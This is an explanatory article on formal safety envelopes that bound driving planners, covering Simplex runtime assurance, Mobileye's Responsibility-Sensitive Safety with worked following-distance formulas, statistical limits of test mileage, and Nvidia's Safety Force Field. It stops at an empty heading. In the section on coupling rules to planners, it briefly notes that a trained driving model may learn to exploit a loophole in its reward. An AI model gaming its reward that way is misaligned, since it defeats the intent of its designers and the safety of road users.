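# Formal safety rules that bound the planner in automated driving

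## What a safety envelope is and where it sits in a driving system

In automated driving, a safety envelope is a set of explicit conditions on a car's motion that the driving software may not breach. While the car meets these conditions, the software drives as its developers programmed or trained it to. When the software is about to breach them, a separate and much simpler component overrides it. The conditions concern physical quantities (distances, speeds, how hard a car can brake), and engineers write them as mathematics so that they can prove what follows from them. Two well-known sets of such rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and the Safety Force Field, from the chip maker Nvidia. The general idea is older than both and comes from control engineering, and airliners use a version of it.

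### The parts of a driving system

For about two decades, developers built driving software as a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify nearby objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle (the automated car itself), and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The data passed between modules is compact and readable, consisting of a box around each object and a predicted trajectory for each box.

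An end-to-end driving model merges this chain into one neural network, or into several that engineers train together as one. Training uses errors in the final driving output to adjust every part of the model, including the part that processes raw images, so the model can learn whatever internal description of the scene works best for driving. That description need not contain boxes, or anything else a person would recognise as a car. The end-to-end approach appeals to engineers because of the "long tail" of rare situations, for which nobody can write enough rules by hand. But they lose the obvious places between modules where they could inspect the system's intermediate results.

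### A refused lane change

If the ego vehicle is behind a lorry on a motorway, the planner may propose moving into the left lane over the next four seconds. Before the vehicle carries out this plan, a checker evaluates the proposed trajectory using the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. In this example, pulling out would force a car approaching fast in the left lane to brake harder than the rules allow the ego vehicle to expect. The checker therefore rejects the lane change, and the ego vehicle stays behind the lorry. The check does not take travel time or comfort into account.

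The checker has to look ahead, because "no collision yet" is a useless condition. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, and it certainly will. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set of states in which the car can still go on satisfying it. For a car heading straight at a wall, with distance *d*, speed *v* and maximum deceleration *b*, the smaller set is

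$$v^2 \le 2bd,$$

which simply says that the stopping distance must fit into the space available. (At 100 miles per hour and a hard 8 m/s², that is about 125 metres.) The envelopes used in traffic have more terms, because the obstacles move, but they also tie distance and speed to what the car can still do.

With such a condition, safety can be proved by induction. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) give the general form of the proof in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The system starts in a safe state, and the checker accepts an action only if every state that could result is safe and leaves at least one further acceptable action. An acceptable action is then always available, and the system never has to leave the safe set. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real car and its surroundings might do, so it does not apply on a road that is icier than the model allows.

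### Four ways to couple rules to a planner

The gentlest coupling replaces the planner's action *a* with the nearest action *â* that passes the check. If the planner proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the rules permit at most 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5. Hobbs and colleagues note that these corrections vary smoothly, so passengers may hardly notice them. But the method takes more computation and needs a mathematical function describing the boundary of the safe set. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this function is hard to find when the obstacles move. "Nearest" may also have no clear meaning when the options are discrete, such as overtaking or staying put.

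A cruder method is the veto. The checker rejects the action, and the car runs a fallback such as braking to a stop in its lane. This is easy to build and analyse, but it can make the ride unpleasant. Near the boundary of the envelope, control may switch repeatedly between planner and fallback, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. Designers can reduce it by keeping the fallback in charge until some release condition holds. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the checker first sends the violated constraints back to the learned part of the system and requests a new action. The fallback runs only if the new action also fails the check.

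Alternatively, the planner can supply several candidate trajectories in order of preference, and an arbiter executes the highest-ranked one that passes. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early example, a 2018 "shield" that checks a ranked list of actions from a learning agent. All the candidates may fail, so the arbiter still needs a fallback already known to be acceptable.

Finally, developers can put the rules into training, by penalising the model whenever it violates them. Similar training is already common. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a two-stage recipe in which a driving model first imitates human drivers, then goes through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), with rewards for larger safety margins and fewer human interventions. This may well produce a much better driver, but it does not bound the model's behaviour. The reward may omit something that matters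 or contain a loophole that the model learns to exploit, and even with a correct reward, the trained model can fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

The difference lies in where the rule ends up. A training penalty survives only as an influence on the network's weights, and no component of the finished car compares the next trajectory with the rule. Correction, veto and selection all put that comparison between the planner and the wheels, in every planning cycle, so an unacceptable action cannot get through no matter how the network arrived at it. (This assumes that the check itself is right and has the right inputs, which is a large assumption.)

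A developer can use both. In experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising the learner each time the safety check intervened improved training. Replacing unsafe actions, the simplest method, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. These are small control problems with no other road users, so the ranking may not carry over to traffic.

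### Simplex, or the doer and the checker

The veto with a fallback goes back to an architecture called Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They can run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then quickly check that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The combined program therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast routine is faulty.

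Driving is harder than sorting because nobody can establish that a steering command is correct by looking at it. Simplex uses a weaker test, allowing a command if the simple controller could still recover after the car carries it out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should fly the aircraft only within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

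Engineers also call the complex part the doer and the simple part the checker. The doer may remain unverified provided that the checker and its fallback are trustworthy. For this, Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the designers have allowed for. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, as long as the checks themselves can be trusted.

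The alternative would be to establish the safety of the whole system by driving it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at one per million hours and argue that society will want automated cars to be a thousand times better. Evidence for one fatality per billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. The thousandfold target is their assumption, and evidence of merely matching human drivers would take 30 million miles by the same reckoning. With either target, a change to the planning software restarts the count. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat a checker's verification when they change the controller it guards, but they warn that the method does not replace having some confidence in that controller.

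Simplex is still appealing even as neural networks have grown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using it during operation because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

### The car that is boxed in

No checker can guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into the surrounded car, that car has no way to avoid the collision. It could be sure of never being boxed in only by staying off every motorway with more than two lanes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say amounts to staying in the parking lot.

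So designers promise only that the car will not *cause* a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that it should be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Krasowski and colleagues report that safety guarantees elsewhere in robotics are narrowed in the same way, under the names "legal" and "passive" safety, so that a violation does not count against the system if other agents make it inevitable.

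A car can crash without violating its guarantee if another driver does something that counts as unreasonable under the rules. Before anything can be proved, someone has to decide how hard the car in front might brake and how suddenly a neighbouring car might change lanes. Those assumptions depend partly on physics and partly on what road users owe each other.

### Missed and needless interventions

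A checker can err by failing to intervene when a collision is coming or by intervening when none is. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the actions that the checker can verify are a subset of the safe actions, so in theory it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. In a real car, it can still miss a needed intervention when a sensor overlooks a vehicle or someone brakes harder than the rules assumed.

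Needless interventions can do harm, as the history of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system suggests. That system takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, and in May 2016 it pulled up a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. Yet its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot indicated during the development work that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. To decide what counted as a nuisance activation, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds to spare was not a nuisance. Passengers in an automated car may be unable to switch off its safety system, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason endangers whoever is following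 it.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, use the term permissiveness for how free a system is to operate without violating its safety constraints. For a car, this means how much useful driving the safety envelope allows. They give the example of following distance, which must be far longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road. Few people would want to use a car that always kept the longer distance. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that lets the car change lanes only into a gap so large that no other driver has to adjust. They regard this as a valid interpretation of "be careful" but a useless one, because in most societies the car would end up blocking traffic.

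Most safety envelopes do not require the vehicle to make progress toward its destination, so a car that rejects every gap in traffic and misses its exit still satisfies them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that work of this kind has focused on collisions, road boundaries and whether a local manoeuvre is feasible, rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its trip.

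### The interface problem

The checker needs to know what is around the car. To refuse the lane change, it needed the position and speed of the car in the left lane, and Koopman and colleagues stress that rules of this type need correct measurements as well as correct physics. In a modular system, the perception module already produces a list of objects that the checker can read. An end-to-end model may go from camera images to a trajectory without producing such a list. The rule then refers to "the vehicle behind in the left lane", but no one can reliably identify anything in the network as that vehicle.

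In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report on a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and researchers. Safety requirements describe the world in terms of meaning, while a neural network works on pixels, and the report calls mapping one onto the other an open challenge. The participants counted safety envelopes among the most promising architectures, but left open what a system should do when a monitor and the learned component it watches disagree.

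One option is to have the network output an object list alongside its trajectory. This takes little extra work, and some jointly trained models still have recognisable perception stages. But the checker then depends on the component it is supposed to check. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the trajectory may not account for the pedestrian and the list may omit them, so the trajectory passes the check.

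The other way is to give the checker its own perception. Bansal and colleagues build on a design that does this with lidar and a classical, non-learned algorithm. Engineers can prove that this algorithm will detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Farther obstacles must be taller to guarantee detection, which limits how fast the car may go. The algorithm detects that something is there but not what it is, and in the original design the car's only response was a full stop. Bansal and colleagues concede that this can reduce performance considerably even when the learned part is working properly.

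The proposed remedy is to let the checker use some learned outputs, which safety certification standards normally forbid. The argument mainly concerns lane detection, and it relies on the lane detector and the obstacle detector being separate functions with no information flowing between them. An engineer can see this separation in a diagram of a modular system, but it is much less clear how anyone would show it for a single network that computes lanes, obstacles and trajectory together.

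## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes that the checker already has a correct list of the surrounding road users, with their positions and speeds. It defines how much room the ego vehicle must keep, when a situation becomes dangerous, and how each driver must respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first published it in 2017. The definitions below come from the sixth and last version, dated October 2018, unless an earlier one is specified.

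Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is intended as a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, the branch of law under which people claim compensation for harm. The duty requires anyone whose actions could hurt others to take reasonable care. A mathematical version should match how people understand the duty, allow the car to drive in ordinary traffic, and let engineers check that the car complies. Checking compliance is difficult because a harmless-looking action could start a chain of events that ends in a crash ten minutes later, and no computer can search all such chains.

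RSS covers only the car's decisions, which can be dangerous even when its computers do not fail. For example, the car might pull out in front of a lorry. Broken hardware and software bugs fall under functional safety, which the car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers.

### The case against proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formal model because they thought that test driving could never supply the evidence. Their target of one fatality per billion hours is roughly the probability, they say, that an aircraft's wing comes off in flight, and a short lemma shows that even 30 billion miles of driving would not be enough to establish it. Suppose a fault has probability *p* in each hour and testers drive for 1/*p* hours. The probability that they never see the fault is

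$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

because 1 − *x* is at least $e^{-2x}$ for small *x*. The bound is loose. For very small *p* the true value is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so more than a third of such test programmes would end with a clean record for a faulty car. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about three times the distance.

Test driving has to start over after a change to the planning software, because the other drivers in earlier recordings would have reacted differently if the car had made different decisions. Engineers can still use recorded footage to test a camera system, since the footage mostly stays valid whatever the software concludes from it.

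Simulation has the same weakness. A simulator might predict one planner's accident rate perfectly, but a new planner might, with a probability of one in a hundred million, do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model that confusion, its accuracy with the first planner would not reveal the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also criticize counting disengagements (moments when a human safety driver has to take over), because a company can keep the count low by testing on easy roads.

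A driverless fleet is now large enough to test this argument. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports about 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its figures, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 50. (EVwire gives 45 fewer, which barely changes the comparison.) Chance affects counts this small, but even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine such crashes, the reduction would exceed 80%.

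Waymo compiled these numbers itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar result for milder crashes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, counting 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

The mileage argument was too pessimistic about comparisons with human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called statistical validation infeasible even for simple claims about accident rates, but Waymo's record supports one such claim rather well. In Waymo's human benchmark, crashes with serious injuries happen about once every 4.4 million miles, which is often enough for a few hundred million miles to show a large difference.

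Waymo's total is less than 1% of the 30-billion-mile target, and at the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reports, the rest would take about 140 years. The headline figure also combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, so it reveals little about fatalities alone. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A fleet's software also changes over the years, so applying the record to the newest release assumes that no update has introduced a rare fault, which no number of past miles can prove.

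### Five rules and a following distance

The formal definitions grew out of five rules that most driving instructors would accept:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing a different one, do so.

Each rule needs a mathematical form because a computer cannot apply a word like "recklessly". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction for logicians and software scientists, describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition mentions only present positions and speeds, so the car can check it instantly. The proper response is a way of driving that is certain to avoid a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds.

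For the first rule, the condition is a minimum gap. Take a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same lane. The front car may suddenly brake, but no harder than $b_{\max}$. The rear car needs a response time *ρ* before its brakes take effect, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at *a*. Then it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

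$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The terms follow the rear car through the manoeuvre. During the response time it covers $v_r\rho$ at its original speed, plus a little more because it is accelerating. It is then moving at $v_r + a\rho$ and needs the third term to stop. The front car also travels some distance before it stops, and the last term subtracts this.

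The formula compares only the two stopping points, so it needs an argument that the cars do not touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. The gap can grow only while the rear car is slower. Once the speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so a car that is safe at both points is safe throughout.

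The following terms are for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a lead car that brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| | Own braking at least 4 m/s² | Own braking at least 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at 25 m/s during the response time | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Own braking distance from 26.5 m/s | 87.8 m | 43.9 m |
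| Lead car's braking distance | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
| Safe gap | 61.6 m | 17.7 m |

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes gently while the lead car brakes hard. Hasuo describes $b_{\min}$ as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the longer gap lets the rear car stop without emergency braking. Increasing the response time from half a second to a full second widens the gap in the left column to about 85 metres.

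Learner drivers are often told to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 50 metres at 25 m/s. Hasuo quotes sample values (0.3 seconds, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s²) that give an RSS distance of 50.4 metres. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that RSS with cautious values doesn't require a much longer gap than learners are taught to leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, who can set different ones for wet or icy roads, or for automated cars that react faster than people.

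Two cars driving towards each other need a separate formula. Each must be able to stop, so the safe gap is the sum of both stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. The same reasoning applies when a car reverses towards a parking space while another approaches from behind. If the approaching car hits the other's rear bumper, the "someone hit me from behind" rule does not make the approaching car responsible.

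### Sideways distance and the proper response

Cars drift a little within their lanes, so a rule that reacted to every sideways movement would trigger constantly. RSS therefore treats a car as having no lateral speed if it drifts back before leaving a narrow band of width *μ*. The lateral distance between two cars is safe if both could accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake sideways, and still end up at least *μ* apart. If two cars are driving straight ahead with a response time of 0.5 seconds, and sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s² (an illustrative value), each could move 25 centimetres towards the other, so the safe distance is half a metre plus *μ*.

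A situation is dangerous only if both the longitudinal and lateral distances are unsafe. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal gap, but they are in no danger while each keeps to its lane. Cars can touch only if they are too close in both directions, so a dangerous period always comes before a collision.

The proper response depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. If the ego vehicle has been following another car and the gap becomes too short, the response is longitudinal. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. According to Mobileye, the rear car brakes until it restores the safe gap or stops.

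If the cars were side by side and one drifted across, both must stop moving laterally towards each other. A car already holding its lane has nothing to correct, so only the car cutting in has to act. This lets RSS express the second rule without having to define recklessness.

The proper response is defined relative to the road rather than to the other vehicle. A car can brake along its lane and stop moving across it at the same time, however many neighbours it has. A rule such as "move away from the car that is too close" would require a car with neighbours too close on both sides to move left and right at once. Where there are no lanes, as in a car park, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace them with the arcs that a car would follow if its driver held the steering roughly steady and braked.

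### Right of way

The longitudinal and lateral safe distances assume that both cars follow the same road direction, which is not the case at a junction. A car approaching on a side road moves sideways at high speed relative to the main road, so the lateral rule alone would make every driver on the main road slow down for it. RSS therefore ranks the routes by priority. A junction is safe, for instance, if the car on the route without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. Two cars can also cross safely if one is clearly ahead and the other can stop behind it, or if they cannot reach the crossing point at the same time.

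Under the RSS principle that priority is "given, not taken", a driver with a green light and enough room to stop must stop for a car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction. RSS therefore treats a green light as giving priority over the routes with a red one, not as determining who is to blame.

### Pedestrians and things out of sight

The same approach applies to pedestrians, with smaller values. Someone standing in a residential street could set off in any direction. With a delay of half a second and both acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula yields only about 5 with the same values.

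Hidden road users are a harder problem. For example, a building may block the view of a car leaving a car park onto a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. If the planner had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed, the car could never pull out. So RSS lets the planner assume a maximum speed, say 60 km/h, and creep forward so that the car could cope with a vehicle at that speed just beyond the edge of its view.

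A child behind a row of parked cars is the most awkward case. The car's cameras may first see the child when the car is only 30 centimetres short of the child's path. Even at 1 m/s, below walking pace, the car needs more than 40 centimetres to stop. A strict rule would make it crawl past every parked car, and an earlier version of the paper looks for a way out. It holds that the car is not responsible if it did not speed up after the child appeared, braked once the response time was over, and was on average slower than the child between that moment and the impact. A car passing at a sideways distance *x* from the hiding place can guarantee this if its speed does not exceed

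$$v_{\max}(x) = b_{\min}\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{b_{\min}}}\right).$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the limit is about 21 km/h at 5 metres and 10.5 km/h at 2 metres. Those speeds are sensible for a street with children about, but the reason behind them is odd because it depends on whether the car or the child was moving faster.

The last version drops the comparison and extends the treatment of hidden cars to pedestrians. The planner may assume that nobody will come out from behind a parked vehicle faster than a reasonable maximum speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. If that maximum is low, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee does not cover a child who sprints out.

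### Why no collision follows

Suppose that every road user starts at a safe distance or at a standstill, and that two of them later collide. Just before the collision, both the longitudinal and lateral distances were unsafe, but at some earlier moment at least one was still safe. From that moment, both road users had to make a proper response in the direction that had been safe. A safe distance is defined as one at which that response prevents contact, so at least one of them must have failed to respond properly. If everyone complies, nobody collides. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia".

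The checker can apply the argument step by step, as in the general proof by induction for safety envelopes. If the next moment is dangerous, the car begins the proper response and keeps it up; otherwise it need not respond. It never has to search the distant future, and it can deal with each neighbour separately and then obey all the resulting limits together. With the values in the example, a car between two others must brake by at least 4 m/s² for the car ahead and by no more than 8 m/s² for the car behind, so it can satisfy both limits.

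An earlier version requires the car to react within the response time, stay within the limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement, never exceed the maximum speed, and perform the proper response whenever a situation is dangerous. The proof assumes that the car measures positions and speeds correctly and that its brakes can deliver $b_{\min}$ on the current road surface. The guarantee of no collisions also requires everyone to follow the rules. If others do not, a car that follows them is guaranteed only that it will not be responsible for a collision.

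The stronger result can still fail when road users are hidden, since a driver cannot respond to a car that nobody has seen. The last version handles this case with another induction, this time over distance. Two road users 10 centimetres apart can certainly see each other. If two that are farther apart cannot, a third must be blocking the view, and it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The third responds properly to both, so they can rely on it and behave as if they had seen each other. The printed proof considers only road users as obstructions, although the paper's own examples include buildings. Presumably the assumed speed limits are meant to cover buildings.

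### Formal checks of the proofs

The original RSS proofs are short and informal, and several are omitted as straightforward. Since 2020, logicians and computer scientists have redone parts of them in stricter formal systems.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the longitudinal rules, including the formula for following distance, are safe both for cars driving in the same direction and for oncoming ones. It uses differential dynamic logic, a system for proving statements about programs that control moving objects. It also proves the rules optimal, meaning that they could not safely allow the car more freedom under the same assumptions. The proofs rely on properties that do not carry over to the lateral rule, because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but its sideways velocity can change direction without such a stop. The paper leaves the lateral case to future work.

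Hasuo makes hidden conditions explicit. In the original paper, the assumption that the front car brakes harder is missing from the lemma that contains the distance formula and appears only in its proof. Hasuo states it with the parameters and calls it crucial. Without it, the formula can give an unsafe gap. Suppose a regulator decides that automated cars can brake at 8 m/s² and that no car ahead will reasonably brake harder than 4 m/s². For two cars at 25 m/s, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by about 0.9 metres during the response time and by another 1.5 metres before its stronger brakes slow it to the front car's speed. If the gap were almost zero at the start, it would hit the front car while both were still moving. (Equal braking, as in the right-hand column of the table, causes no trouble.) The original paper's suggestion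 that regulators might set a higher $b_{\min}$ for automated cars could lead to this kind of mistake.

Each traffic situation needs its own condition and proof, and deriving these by hand does not scale to a whole road network. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that computes the conditions needed for junctions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic in which each statement has four parts: what must be true at the start, what the car does, what will be true at the end, and what stays true throughout, such as the absence of a collision. The end condition can be a goal, such as having stopped at a chosen spot on the hard shoulder, and the paper uses the logic to derive a rule for pulling over. This version of RSS can therefore be used to prove that a manoeuvre reaches its goal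 as well as that it is safe, whereas most safety envelopes address only safety.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates the RSS rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and leaves out the physics. In this reading, RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving and permits it to drive assertively, and what counts as aggressive depends on the society. The translation makes it possible to derive consequences from the rules, but it works at the level of decisions such as "change lanes", so it cannot be used to find an error in a safe distance.

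### Responsibility, fault and evasive manoeuvres

Mobileye at first presented RSS largely as a way to determine blame. When Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, introduced the model in Seoul in October 2017, Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported that a car using it would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reported that some people took this for an attempt to escape liability. Shashua replied that the model was meant to define safety and establish whether a car can guarantee it, and that automated cars would never reach mass production without such a model.

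Hasuo is more open about the commercial use of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, noting that manufacturers do not know where their liability ends and that a clear boundary would help them sell automated cars.

Responsibility is a technical term in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to respond properly at some point between the last safe moment and the impact. Both parties can be responsible. A court, by contrast, asks whether each driver took reasonable care, and it may consider factors that RSS does not represent, such as whether a driver sounded the horn.

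Responsibility as RSS defines it can differ sharply from legal responsibility. The limits in RSS describe reasonable behaviour, not what a car can physically do, and anyone who exceeds them in a dangerous situation immediately becomes responsible. If $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child, that driver shares responsibility under RSS for being hit from behind, though probably few courts would agree.

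Under RSS, some collisions are also nobody's fault. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. To rule out a collision, the ego vehicle would always have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary vehicle hidden ahead. At 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s², that requires a gap of at least 45 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider far more than people keep on a motorway. They therefore allow the ego vehicle to drive on the assumption that the driver in front is also behaving properly. If that driver is not, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary one without breaking a rule, and the driver who swerved is not involved in the collision. Earlier versions of the paper stated that every accident has at least one culprit. The last version drops this claim and mostly replaces "blame time",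 the term for the last safe moment, with "danger threshold time".

A more serious objection is that a car can stay blameless and still hit someone it could have missed. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, so according to the paper it can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

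The fifth rule addresses this by requiring a car to avoid a crash if it can. An earlier version required only that a car brake by some minimum amount when another cut in too close, even though the other car was at fault. The last version extends the duty to steering, so when the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle, the ego vehicle must swerve too if it can. Mobileye says the car must then be ready to cross lane markings or use the hard shoulder, since avoiding the crash takes priority over the rules against doing so.

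This answers much of the objection, but the fifth rule does not have the same backing as the others. The proof that nobody collides does not use it, because nobody needs to evade anything if everyone complies. When someone does not comply, "if you can" depends on what evasive maneuver the car can find in a fraction of a second, and "without causing another" depends on predicting what the surrounding drivers will do, which RSS was designed to avoid.

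The rule also applies only after the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, and does not limit the car's speed before that. A careful human driver who sees a child fidgeting at a red light eases off the accelerator. RSS permits the planner to do the same but does not require it. Waymo's crash counts include every collision regardless of fault, so they reflect the effect of such caution, which a record of who broke which rule would not.

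## Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has separate rules for following, cutting in and crossing. Nvidia's Safety Force Field covers all three with one requirement, based on the space and time each road user needs to stop. NVIDIA (2019) announced it on 18 March 2019 as a main component of its DRIVE AV driving software. Its designers, David Nistér, Hon-Leung Lee, Julia Ng and Yizhou Wang, wrote a mathematical paper, *The Safety Force Field*, and a shorter guide for general readers. They also set out equations for the method in a patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

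### Braking in one dimension

Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, start from the principle that every road user should carry out a safety procedure, or do something equivalent, before it is too late. A safety procedure is a manoeuvre that the designers assume a road user can always perform. For a car, it means braking to a stop. A car heading for a wall must therefore start braking by the time its stopping distance equals its distance to the wall. Braking that late would be unpleasant for passengers, but the designers wanted the weakest requirement that still prevents the collision, and the planner can always brake earlier.

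A car's claimed set contains every position it could occupy at each moment if its braking stays between two schedules. One is the gentlest braking that still counts as carrying out the safety procedure, and the other is the hardest braking the car can physically achieve. In an example from the patent application by Nister and colleagues, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour stops within four seconds on the gentle schedule and three on the hard one, so it could come to rest anywhere from about 40 to 54 metres ahead. A stationary obstacle's claimed set contains the same positions at all times.

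Two road users' claimed sets intersect only if the two could be in the same place at the same time. Before the sets intersect, and for as long as they do, each road user must carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as good.

Suppose two cars approach each other in one lane at 15 and 10 m/s, and the safety procedure of each is to brake at 5 m/s². Their claimed sets touch when the gap equals the sum of their stopping distances:

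$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 \text{ m}.$$

Both cars must brake when the gap between them shrinks to 32.5 metres. The slower car stops after two seconds and the faster one after three, leaving them nose to nose. At any larger gap, neither car is restricted.

When one car follows another, the front of the follower's claimed set meets the back of the leader's. Only the follower has to act, because the two sets would overlap more if the leader braked. The leader may brake as hard as it physically can. With the values used earlier for RSS (both cars at 25 m/s, the follower braking at 4 m/s² or more and the leader at 8 m/s² or less), the claimed sets touch at a gap of 39 metres, compared with the RSS distance of 61.6 metres.

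The other 22.5 metres come from the response time, which RSS includes in its formula. Nistér and colleagues leave it out because they want a standard to govern what other road users can observe, namely when a car starts to brake or steer. A car with slow computers has to send its commands earlier. In practice each developer adds a margin, so the distance on the road may be much the same. The patent application describes one way to calculate this margin. The car works out its own position from the commands it has already sent, and considers every position other road users could have reached by the time its next command takes effect.

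### Steering, pedestrians and hidden road users

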